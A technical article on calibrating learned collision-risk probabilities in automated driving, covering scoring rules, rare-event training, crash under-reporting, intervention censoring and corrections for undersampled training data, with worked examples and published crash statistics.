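# Calibration of learned risk probabilities for autonomous vehicles when data are sparse and biased

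## What a learned risk probability claims

Many automated driving systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle without a human driver, include a model that estimates how dangerous the present moment is. Older models are hand-written rules, while newer ones are neural networks that take in the scene and output a number between 0 and 1. This number is a learned risk probability when it represents the chance that a stated hazard, such as a collision, will occur within a stated time or distance. For example, if the model gives a 0.02 probability of a collision within three seconds, about 2 in every 100 moments that receive this number should end in a collision within that time. A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

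People who build motion planners seldom check whether their risk probabilities are calibrated. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) point out that evaluations of planners with a limit on collision risk usually measure collision rates or task success and treat the planner's uncertainty estimates as ground truth.

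### Where the numbers come from

One source is the collision check inside a planner, the component that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, built one in simulation. Their planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories. A learned predictor then gives every nearby road user $i$ a probability $e_i$ of being there at all, and several possible futures $m$ with probabilities $w_{im}$. Let $s_c(i,m)$ be 1 if candidate $c$ misses road user $i$ in future $m$, and 0 if it hits. The chance that the candidate stays free of collision is

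$$P_c=\prod_i\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_m w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big]$$

and its risk is $1-P_c$. With a single pedestrian who is really there with probability 0.9, and who would then step into the path with probability 0.2, the product is $0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$ and the risk is 0.18. The vehicle executes the candidate closest to the planner's own choice among those whose risk stays within a fixed budget.

The multiplication assumes that road users move independently of each other, which is not quite true, and the predictor's probabilities can also be wrong. Li and colleagues tested the predicted risks in simulated towns that the predictor had not been trained on. Where the predicted risk was 0.35, the observed collision frequency was 0.24. The prediction erred on the safe side, but it overstated the collision frequency by almost half.

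Another source is a monitor that runs beside an end-to-end driving model, a network that turns sensor input more or less directly into a trajectory. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), practical systems of this type will probably need a runtime component that constrains or monitors the learned planner. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Liang, Lou and colleagues attached a small probe to three such models and trained it in simulation to flag any collision, missed red light or stop sign, or departure from the route that would occur within the next two seconds. The probe's score was 0.97 as one simulated car approached a guardrail, which it then hit.

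Nothing in the paper supports reading that score as a 97% chance. Liang and colleagues gave the rare failure frames extra weight in training, which pushes scores up. They report how well the scores rank moments by risk and how early the warnings come, but not whether the scores match how often failures occur.

A forecast of crashes per mile concerns the whole vehicle instead of a moment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that a third party estimate this figure in simulated traffic before a company deploys at scale. They write the crash rate as

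$$P(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(A\mid x)\big],\qquad x\sim P(x)$$

that is, the chance of a crash $A$ in a driving environment $x$, averaged over environments in the proportions in which the vehicle will meet them. Those proportions depend on the operational design domain: the environmental, roadway, traffic and operational conditions in which the system is meant to drive, as Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, define it. The same car has one crash rate on dry suburban streets and another on icy motorways, so a rate means little until someone names the domain.

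A learned risk probability also means little unless the vehicle's driving policy is specified. *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (Wulfe et al., 2018) predicts highway collisions 10 to 20 seconds ahead. It defines its target as the probability of a collision given the current scene and the policy the vehicle will follow until the prediction horizon. If a software update makes the car brake earlier, the true probability changes even if the scene is the same.

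### From three seconds to a million miles

The probability of a collision within three seconds applies to a scene, whereas crashes per million miles is a rate over an amount of driving. Comparing them requires a conversion using exposure, which is the miles, hours or scenes over which events could have occurred.

For a scene, the outcome is a yes or a no. Cheng and colleagues label the moment $t$ in a recording with

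$$y_t=\mathbf{1}\big[0<\tau_{\mathrm{col}}-\tau_t\le H\big]$$

which equals 1 if the collision time $\tau_{\mathrm{col}}$ lies after the present time $\tau_t$ but no more than $H$ seconds after it. A model that predicts $y_t$ has to cover the whole window, and there is an easy way to get this wrong. For any single future instant, an engineer can compute the probability that two vehicles' predicted positions overlap. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, explain why this does not answer the three-second question. Integrating overlap probabilities over time gives a quantity measured in seconds, which is no probability at all, and taking the largest one is only a rule of thumb. What the question needs is a collision rate, the probability per second that the other vehicle crosses the boundary of one's own car. The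 integral of that rate over three seconds is a probability. (Their formula for the rate is strictly an upper bound, though often a close one.)

Rates also lead from seconds to miles. If collisions come at a low average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the average probability per scene is $p\approx\lambda H$. A vehicle with average speed $v$ covers $vH$ miles in that window, so

$$\text{collisions per mile}\approx\frac{p}{vH}$$

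where $p$ is the average over all the driving and not over the scenes that somebody found interesting enough to save.

A hypothetical log contains 10 million non-overlapping scored scenes, each three seconds long, and the hazard follows in 100 of them. The base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is therefore 1 in 100,000 scenes. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, each scene covers 0.025 miles, so the log covers 250,000 miles and the rate is 400 hazards per million miles.

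That is a lot for collisions. Wulfe and colleagues put the American collision rate at about two per million vehicle miles. The same conversion gives one scene in 20 million, so a log of this size would contain half of one such scene on average. The hazard in the invented log must therefore be more common than a crash, or the driving must be much worse than a human's. Driving that bad does occur in simulation. *TeraSim* (2025) reports $4.16\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile for the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, against $1.86\times10^{-6}$ for an average human driver. By the same arithmetic, Autoware would crash in about one scene in 10,000.

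### Three levels of calibration

Much of the vocabulary for risk models comes from medical statisticians, who have studied them for longer than car makers have. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, arranged definitions of calibration in a hierarchy from lax to strict. Three of these levels matter most for driving.

Calibration *on average* requires only that the mean predicted probability equal the base rate, which is the fraction of cases in which a hazard occurs.

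A risk score is calibrated *at each predicted value* if, for every score $r$, a fraction $r$ of the scenes with that score turn out hazardous. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines this formally as $P[Y=1\mid S=r]=r$ for all $r$ between 0 and 1, where $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome.

Calibration *within each condition* requires $P[Y=1\mid S=r,\,C=c]=r$ for every condition $c$ on a chosen list, such as night, rain and junctions. A model calibrated within each condition is also calibrated at each predicted value, and a model calibrated at each predicted value is also calibrated on average, but neither converse holds.

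Suppose the invented log has 8 million daytime scenes, with 40 hazards among them, and 2 million night scenes, with 60. A model assigns a probability of 5 per million to 9 million scenes and 55 per million to the other million, and spreads the higher probability evenly over day and night.

| Scenes | Number | Hazards predicted | Hazards that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 million | 100 | 100 |
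| Score of 5 per million | 9 million | 45 | 80 |
| Score of 55 per million | 1 million | 55 | 20 |
| Day | 8 million | 80 | 40 |
| Night | 2 million | 20 | 60 |

The model's average predicted hazard rate matches the observed rate. However, it predicts just over half as many hazards as occur at its low score, and nearly three times as many as occur at its high score. At night, it predicts only a third as many as occur.

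The failure by score is that the scores are too spread out. *Calibration* (2019), a medical guide to the subject, measures this spread with a calibration slope, which should equal 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, and here the slope is 0.34.

The failure at night is harder to detect because a model can have it and still pass a check at each predicted value. A model that gives every scene a risk of 10 per million, the overall hazard frequency, is correct at its only predicted value, but it predicts 20 hazards at night where 60 occur. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among cases with the same prediction from the risk among cases with the same inputs. A model that gives many different scenes the same score can match their average risk while being wrong about the risk of each scene.

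The strictest requirement is that the probability be right for every possible combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues call this strong calibration and write in the title of their abstract that it "occurs only in utopia". The workable compromise is to require calibration under each condition on a chosen list. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* does something similar for hospitals, testing a model within groups by race, gender, facility and payor. A list for driving would start from the operational design domain, and choosing its conditions means judging where an error would do harm.

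### Ranking is something else

Discrimination is the ability to give riskier scenes higher scores than safer ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous scene scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model that gives every scene a risk of 10 per million has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. It is well calibrated at the one value it predicts, but it cannot distinguish riskier scenes from safer ones. A model that gives day scenes 5 per million and night scenes 30 per million matches the hazard frequencies in both and has a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Multiplying all of that model's scores by 100 leaves the ranking and the ROC-AUC unchanged, but the model then predicts 10,000 hazards where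 100 occur.

ROC-AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases by risk, so the headline result of Liang and colleagues, 0.833 on one driving model against 0.715 for the best rival monitor, is not evidence of calibration. Their monitor may not need to be calibrated, because an alarm whose threshold is set from recorded data needs only the ranking. A planner that compares risk with a fixed budget needs accurate probabilities. Serfling and colleagues describe how overconfident inputs lead the planner to accept paths whose estimated risk is within its limit but whose actual risk exceeds it, while underconfident inputs make the robot freeze. Worse, if a prediction is so uncertain that it spreads an obstacle's possible positions over a wide area, the risk at any one spot can fall below the limit, and the planner drives on.

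### Two scores for probability forecasts

Calibration has its own diagnostics, among them the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps. It also helps to have a single score that a forecaster cannot improve by shading the truth. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Serfling and colleagues bring two of them to motion planning. For $N$ scenes with predicted probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 if the hazard followed, 0 if not), the Brier score is

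$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (p_i-y_i)^2$$

and the log loss is

$$\mathrm{LL}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. To see that the Brier score is proper, let the true probability be $q$. The expected score of a forecast $p$ is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Only the squared term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$. The expected log loss is also lowest there.

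Both scores reward calibration and discrimination together, but they behave very differently when events are rare. These are the values for five sets of forecasts on the invented log:

| Forecast | Brier score (× 10⁻⁶) | Log loss (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every scene | 10.000000 | infinite |
| 1 per million for every scene | 9.999981 | 1.392 |
| 10 per million for every scene | 9.999900 | 1.251 |
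| 5 or 55 per million, as in the earlier table | 10.000025 | 1.273 |
| 5 per million by day, 30 by night | 9.999800 | 1.213 |

A model that assigns zero probability to every hazard comes within one part in 10,000 of the best Brier score in the table. The Brier score squares errors, so differences between tiny probabilities barely affect it, and the 100 hazards contribute nearly the same amount whichever small probability the model assigns. Log loss adds $-\ln p$ for each hazard that occurs, where $p$ is the forecast probability, so it responds to ratios. Forecasts ten times too low give a log loss 11% higher than the base rate does, and a forecast of zero gives an infinite loss after a single crash. That severity is arguably right for safety, but it lets one mislabelled scene dominate the total.

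The 5-or-55 model ranks scenes slightly better than a constant prediction does (its ROC-AUC is 0.55), but it does worse on both scores. Its miscalibrated probabilities worsen the scores by more than its ranking improves them.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a network can get these probabilities wrong because safety-critical events are rare and occur in a space with a huge number of dimensions, so most of the data contain very little information about those events. In perception, they write, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the standard remedies for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

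They also give a theorem comparing two estimates of the gradient, the direction in which a network takes small steps to improve. Both are computed from a batch of examples, but one uses every example and the other keeps only the contributions of the critical ones. If ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and the size of a contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical, then both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the all-data estimate is at least $10^r$ times larger, where $r=-\log_{10}P(\text{critical})$. If 1 in 100,000 examples is critical, the variance is at least 100,000 times larger.

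The assumption about ordinary examples fits a risk probability badly, because harmless scenes lower the predicted probabilities, and a model that saw only hazards could never learn the base rate. Training is still difficult because hazards are so rare. In the invented log, about 99 in 100 batches of 1,000 scenes contain no hazard. Nearly every step therefore teaches the network to lower its estimates, and the rare corrections are large and abrupt. Safer driving makes this worse because it leaves fewer events to learn from.

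A planner's collision check has the same problem because it relies on a trajectory predictor. Wang, Yeo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps* that these predictors learn mostly from ordinary driving, so they assign too little probability to aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking. In a preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) give one in a million as an example of the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, and warn that at this scale a small absolute error could be fatal. If the true probability were one in a million, an estimate of one in ten million would be off by less than 0.000001 but too low by a factor of ten.

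Having many variables also makes risk harder to estimate. The preprint cites a standard result that approximating a smoothly varying function of $d$ variables to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations. With $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 100 evaluations for two variables and ten billion for ten. Risk models need many variables. Wulfe and colleagues found in simulation that the traits of surrounding drivers, such as attentiveness and aggressiveness, become more informative about collision risk the further ahead one predicts, and each nearby driver has their own traits.

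Data become sparse even when scenes are described crudely. Ten yes-or-no conditions (night, rain, junction, pedestrians present and so on) give 1,024 possible combinations. The invented log has 100 hazards, so at least 924 of those combinations contain none. A combination may have no recorded hazards because it is safe or because the fleet has hardly driven it, and the count is zero either way.

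## Defining the hazard and recording its outcomes

A count of zero can also result from how the record was made. The hazard may have happened and nobody reported it, or a safety driver may have braked before it could happen. The people who compiled the log may also have defined "hazard" differently. A risk model trained on such a record learns the wrong frequencies, and testing it against the same record will not reveal the error.

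### A definition that someone can check

An engineer might define the hazard for a three-second risk model as follows: *within three seconds of time $t$, with the current software driving throughout and no human taking over, the vehicle touches a person, another vehicle or a fixed object, and the contact either changes a vehicle's velocity by at least 6 mph or hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 5 mph or more.* Two people who label the same recordings separately should nearly always agree on whether this definition applies, whereas they would not agree on "a dangerous situation within three seconds".

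The speed thresholds come from *Fractional Collisions* (2025), by Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro, who use them to separate crashes that injure people from crashes that only damage property.

Even "contact" needs a definition. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, counts an automated vehicle as involved in a crash if it hits something or if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to a crash between others. US police databases count only vehicles that made contact. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, therefore excludes its no-contact reports when it compares itself with human drivers. It also excludes collisions with its cars while they are stationary in legal parking spaces.

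The definition above requires the software to drive throughout, but NHTSA's order covers a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. If the software gave up control five seconds before the car hit a wall, the crash belongs in NHTSA's records but falls outside the definition. NHTSA uses the broader rule because it is looking for defects, and a late handover may be one. The narrower definition suits a planner, which must predict what happens if it keeps driving.

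### How the definition changes the base rate

Waymo publishes crash rates for human drivers on the kinds of streets where its cars operate, using several definitions of a crash. The last column gives these rates per three-second scene, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

| Event | Crashes per million miles | Frequency per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury to anyone | 3.77 | 1 in 11 million |
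| Airbag deploys in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1 in 25 million |
| Airbag deploys in the driver's own vehicle | 1.06 | 1 in 38 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 1 in 190 million |

For the same driving, the base rate is 18 times higher under the first definition than under the last. A model that predicts injuries of any kind will therefore seem to greatly overestimate risk if someone tests it against serious injuries alone. The choice of which vehicle's airbag deployments to count also changes the rate by half.

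Counting near-collisions changes the event rate much more. Roy-Singh and colleagues searched nearly 8 million miles of data from SHRP2, an American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars. They found 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions between two road users on surface streets, excluding those in which someone rear-ended the volunteer's car. That is about 4 events per million miles counting only collisions, and 66 counting both.

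### Crashes that the police never hear about

Most human crash rates come from police reports, and many drivers never file one. Some want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The law also doesn't require drivers to report minor crashes, usually those with damage below about $1,000, although the threshold varies by state.

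NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo gives NHTSA's figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same study both times. Roy-Singh and colleagues cite 55%, counted by vehicle, from an earlier edition of the study. The injury estimate is therefore more consistent, and anyone who needs the property-damage figure would need to check what the original tables count.

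Let $u$ be the fraction of crashes that go unreported. A model trained on reported crashes learns the rate

$$\lambda_{\text{learned}}=(1-u)\,\lambda_{\text{true}}$$

so the correction is to divide by $1-u$. Imagine that the 100 hazards in the invented log of 10 million scenes are injury crashes and that the labels come from police reports. With $u=0.32$, only 68 of them have a label. A model that fits these labels perfectly on average predicts 6.8 per million scenes when the truth is 10 per million. Dividing by 0.68, which is the same as multiplying by 1.47, restores the right rate. Adding 32% to the reported number is a tempting mistake, and it gives only 90 crashes.

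This correction works for every scene only if drivers are equally likely to report every crash. Suppose they report 80% of the 40 daytime crashes and 60% of the 60 night crashes. That gives 32 and 36 reports, again 68 in total.

| Scenes | True crashes | Reported crashes | After dividing by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 32 | 47 |
| Night | 60 | 36 | 53 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 100 |

The corrected total is right, but the daytime risk is now 18% too high and the night risk 12% too low. Correcting for under-reporting with a national figure can therefore make a model calibrated on average but leave it miscalibrated within each condition. Waymo applies the 32% correction to its any-injury benchmark and notes evidence that under-reporting varies by location. It doesn't correct the count of airbag crashes, because no estimate of their under-reporting exists.

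### What automated fleets must report

Companies that run automated vehicles record incidents that human drivers would not usually report. From 2021, an NHTSA order required these companies to report almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

The version in force since June 16, 2025 is narrower. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag or requires a tow truck. It reports other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report a crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or if its vehicle did the striking. It therefore no longer has to report a light bump to a stationary robotaxi. Training data drawn from reports on both sides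 of that date would include fewer minor contacts after it, even if the driving had not changed.

Damage thresholds do not make the two kinds of record fully comparable either. IIHS points out that driverless cars carry expensive sensors that minor impacts can break, so their damage reaches $1,000 in less severe crashes. NHTSA also reports that companies filing under earlier versions of the order mislabeled some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

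In its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA leaves the order unchanged and declines to require reports of near misses or successful automated interventions, because they would increase the reporting burden. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation.

### The insurance institute's recount

If human records omit minor crashes that fleet records include, one way to compare the two is to work out which fleet crashes a human would have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurance institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this by reading the reports.

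The researchers started with 1,692 records filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred under manual control, and two more because their narratives were too incomplete to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually did not count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

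They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. The first two groups together make up 22%.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that they coded consistently and, if anything, counted too many crashes as reportable. But the percentages also imply that there were signs of police involvement in about 87 of the 159 crashes that the coders kept and about 92 of the 577 that they discarded. This makes the 22% figure look less solid, though it does not refute the coding, because a driverless car may well attract police to a minor crash that two human drivers would have settled between themselves.

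Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the study could compute rates for Waymo alone. Its driverless cars had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
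|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result rests on two crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. A standard 95% interval for a count of two runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the data from Austin cannot settle whether the cars were safer or more dangerous there. The interval for San Francisco ends only just below the human rate. (Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, so the study covers an early part of its record.)

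The overall result also depends heavily on the coding. Of the 736 incidents in the federal data, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 gives about 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the coders felt sure about gives 0.5 per million for the same cars and miles, 88% below the human rate. Some filter is necessary because the human rate excludes parking-lot scrapes, and including the "possibly reportable" incidents is a cautious choice.

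Injuries are easier to identify, but injury counts are also biased by how many people are in the car. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, which lowers the injury count even if the driving is no safer. This is one reason to define severity by the change in velocity.

Geography can affect a human crash benchmark more than under-reporting does. Teoh and colleagues found 1.36 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Phoenix and 1.75 in Los Angeles. Dividing by 0.68 to correct for under-reporting gives 2.00 and 2.57, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco, the same correction raises 1.28 to 1.88, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. A developer who wants a human base rate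 for San Francisco could therefore choose either of two published figures, one about five times the other.

### Collisions that an intervention prevented

Trained safety drivers in test fleets also prevent crashes by taking over. The log then shows a dangerous approach followed by three seconds without contact, and the label is 0.

An outcome is censored when observation stops before the outcome can appear. The usual methods for censored data assume that the interruption is unrelated to how close the event was. That assumption fails badly here because safety drivers take over when a collision looks likely. The raw labels record these scenes as ending safely, so a model trained on those labels underestimates the risk in the most dangerous scenes. Deleting the scenes does not help, because it removes the riskiest part of the data.

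When the planner avoids a collision by braking, the correct label depends on how the probability will be used. If the model forecasts how often this vehicle will crash with this planner, the label should be 0. But if the planner will use the probability to decide whether to brake, it needs the probability of a collision without braking. A model trained on scenes in which the planner always braked in time could rate them as safe, and a planner that relied on the model would then stop braking.

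The standard method is to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator on board. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it continue driving in simulation. They used the software version that had been running in the car, because Waymo had already learned from these events and a newer version would have made the results look too good.

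Schwall and colleagues then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap does not prove that a collision would have happened. Suppose the software begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator, seeing that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and keeps going. In the simulation the car slows down and the recorded car behind drives through it, because its driver had no reason to brake when the recording was made. In such cases they replaced the recorded path with a model of human reactions, in which the other driver brakes or swerves after a delay and within normal human limits.

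More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but including the rest raises contacts per million miles from about 3.3 to 7.7. The fleet had 20 real contacts, and another 27 takeovers would have ended in contact. (The paper lists 18 actual and 29 simulated events because it counts two of the real contacts as simulated, since they would have been worse without the operator.) Five of the eight events severe enough to deploy an airbag in some vehicle came from simulation.

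The mix of crashes changed as well. Fourteen of the 18 actual events were rear-end collisions, almost all of them minor. Of the 15 angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, 14 were simulated. An operator can often prevent a crash at a junction but can do little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. A risk model trained only on the actual events would therefore learn almost nothing about junction crashes.

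### How other drivers would have reacted

Schwall and colleagues gave every other road user a single fixed reaction, although they knew that reaction times vary between people and can determine whether two cars collide. In one simulated event, a driver approached the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. The researchers judged this driver to be badly impaired or tired and assumed he or she would not react. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If they had assumed that the driver would wake up and swerve, they might have counted seven airbag-level events instead of eight.

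Roy-Singh and colleagues replace the single reaction with a distribution. For each conflict, they find the moment at which the other driver could first have noticed the danger, then simulate many reactions $k$ with different delays and braking strengths, each with a probability $P(k)$. The result is what they call a fractional collision:

$$F=\sum_k P(k)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reaction } k \text{ ends in a collision}]$$

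In their example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. The modelled drivers have a 20% chance of a crash that causes injury, a 30% chance of one that causes only damage, and a 50% chance of avoiding the cyclist, so $F=0.5$. $F$ can be used directly as a training label $y$, because the log loss works for any $y$ between 0 and 1. The single prediction that minimizes this loss for a group of scenes is the average of their $F$ values.

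A test of the method used 82 scenes from SHRP2 of conflicts involving human drivers, 17 of which had ended in a collision. The fractions added up to 17.15 collisions, while a simpler model in which nobody reacts gave 34.

That total is nearly perfect only because two errors cancel out. The method predicted 14 injury-level crashes, against 10 that occurred, and 3 damage-only crashes, against 7. The total also depends on the choice of scenes. The test set had about four near-collisions for every collision, while the full SHRP2 search had 15. The method predicted an average of 0.74 collisions for each scene that ended in a collision and 0.07 for each that did not. If those averages held for all 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions in the full search, the method would predict about 59 collisions, nearly 80% too many. The chosen near-collisions may have been harder than typical ones, which would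 make the true excess smaller, but the published match does not show that the method gets the base rate right on ordinary driving.

In a set of dashcam recordings, the method instead underpredicted collisions, estimating about 79 when 131 had happened. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the data they bought, which included only 37 near-collisions alongside the 131 collisions. Recordings selected because they end in a crash overrepresent drivers who reacted late, while the model assumes an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger.

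Without a separate model of inattentive drivers, the repair makes the roads look safer than they are. The replayed recordings can instead overstate the risk, because once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, other road users carry on as if it had not, and may even accelerate into it before the reaction model takes effect. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept the inflated risk because they want to find every software fault, but it would bias an estimate of the base rate.

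Each scene's label should record whether the outcome was real or simulated and, if simulated, which reaction model the simulation used. If a developer trains and tests a risk model on outcomes from the same simulator, good agreement between predictions and outcomes may only mean that the model has learned the simulator's assumptions about human drivers.

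## Correcting for how training examples were selected

A model trained on correct labels can still give wrong probabilities, because developers rarely train on scenes in the same proportions as the fleet recorded them. Hazards are so rare that developers increase their share of the training set. Some keep every hazard and discard most ordinary scenes. Others program the cars to upload only scenes that set off a trigger, such as hard braking. Developers can also copy hazards, generate synthetic ones or give each hazard more weight in training. Each method changes how common hazards appear to be, which changes the model's probabilities.

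Discarding ordinary scenes loses little information. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe a dataset on wars with 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year. Only 1,042 of these pairs were at war, and most of the others were pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. King and Zeng argue that researchers could delete nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with only a minor effect on the conclusions, provided they correct for the deletion.

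The same is true of the invented log. Suppose a developer keeps all 100 hazards and a random 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary scenes, about 10,000 in all. The estimated log odds ratio, which measures how much riskier night is than day, has only 1.5% more variance than with the full log, because the small number of hazards limits its precision. But hazards now make up 1% of the training data instead of 0.001%.

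### The correction for discarded scenes

Take $n$ scenes that look alike to the model, each with a true hazard probability $p$. They contain $np$ hazards, all of which the developer keeps, and $n(1-p)$ ordinary scenes, of which the developer keeps a share $b$. In what remains, the hazard frequency is

$$s=\frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}$$

and a model that fits the reduced data perfectly outputs $s$. Solving for $p$ gives the prior correction:

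$$p=\frac{bs}{bs-s+1}$$

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. It is easier to remember in odds form, $p/(1-p)=b\,s/(1-s)$, which multiplies the model's odds by $b$, the share of ordinary scenes kept. With $b=0.001$, as in the invented log, the outputs convert as follows.

| Model output $s$ | True probability $p$ |
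|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.00011 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 |

An output of 0.5 therefore means a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The correction never changes the ranking of scenes, but when the output is close to 1, a small change in it causes a large change in the corrected risk. Raising the output from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, raises the risk from 9% to 50%, so a slightly overconfident model can be badly wrong after correction in the scenes where the planner most needs an accurate estimate.

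Discarding scenes can even improve the ranking. It spreads low probabilities further apart, which makes them easier to rank, but it also makes each estimate noisier because the model has fewer examples. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived a condition for when the first effect outweighs the second and tested it on simulated data. In a task where 5% of examples were events, the condition held for 89% of the test points, and for those points the rank correlation with the true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. In an easier task with 25% events, the condition failed for about a third of the points, and there the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

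### Copies, weights and synthetic hazards

Copying each hazard 1,000 times has the same effect on the odds as keeping 1 ordinary scene in 1,000. So does multiplying the loss on every hazard by a class weight of $w=1{,}000$. For any $w$, the output that minimizes the weighted log loss on scenes with hazard probability $p$ is $wp/(wp+1-p)$. This is the equation for $s$ with $b=1/w$, so the same correction applies.

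SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates a new example at a random point on the line in feature space between a recorded hazard and one of the hazards most similar to it.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compares these methods on five public datasets, none of them about driving. Liu trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees, using each resampling method to make the two classes equally common. The table shows the expected calibration error in each case.

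| Dataset | Common cases per rare case | Untreated | Class weights | Copies | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| Credit | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| Speech sounds | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| Income | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

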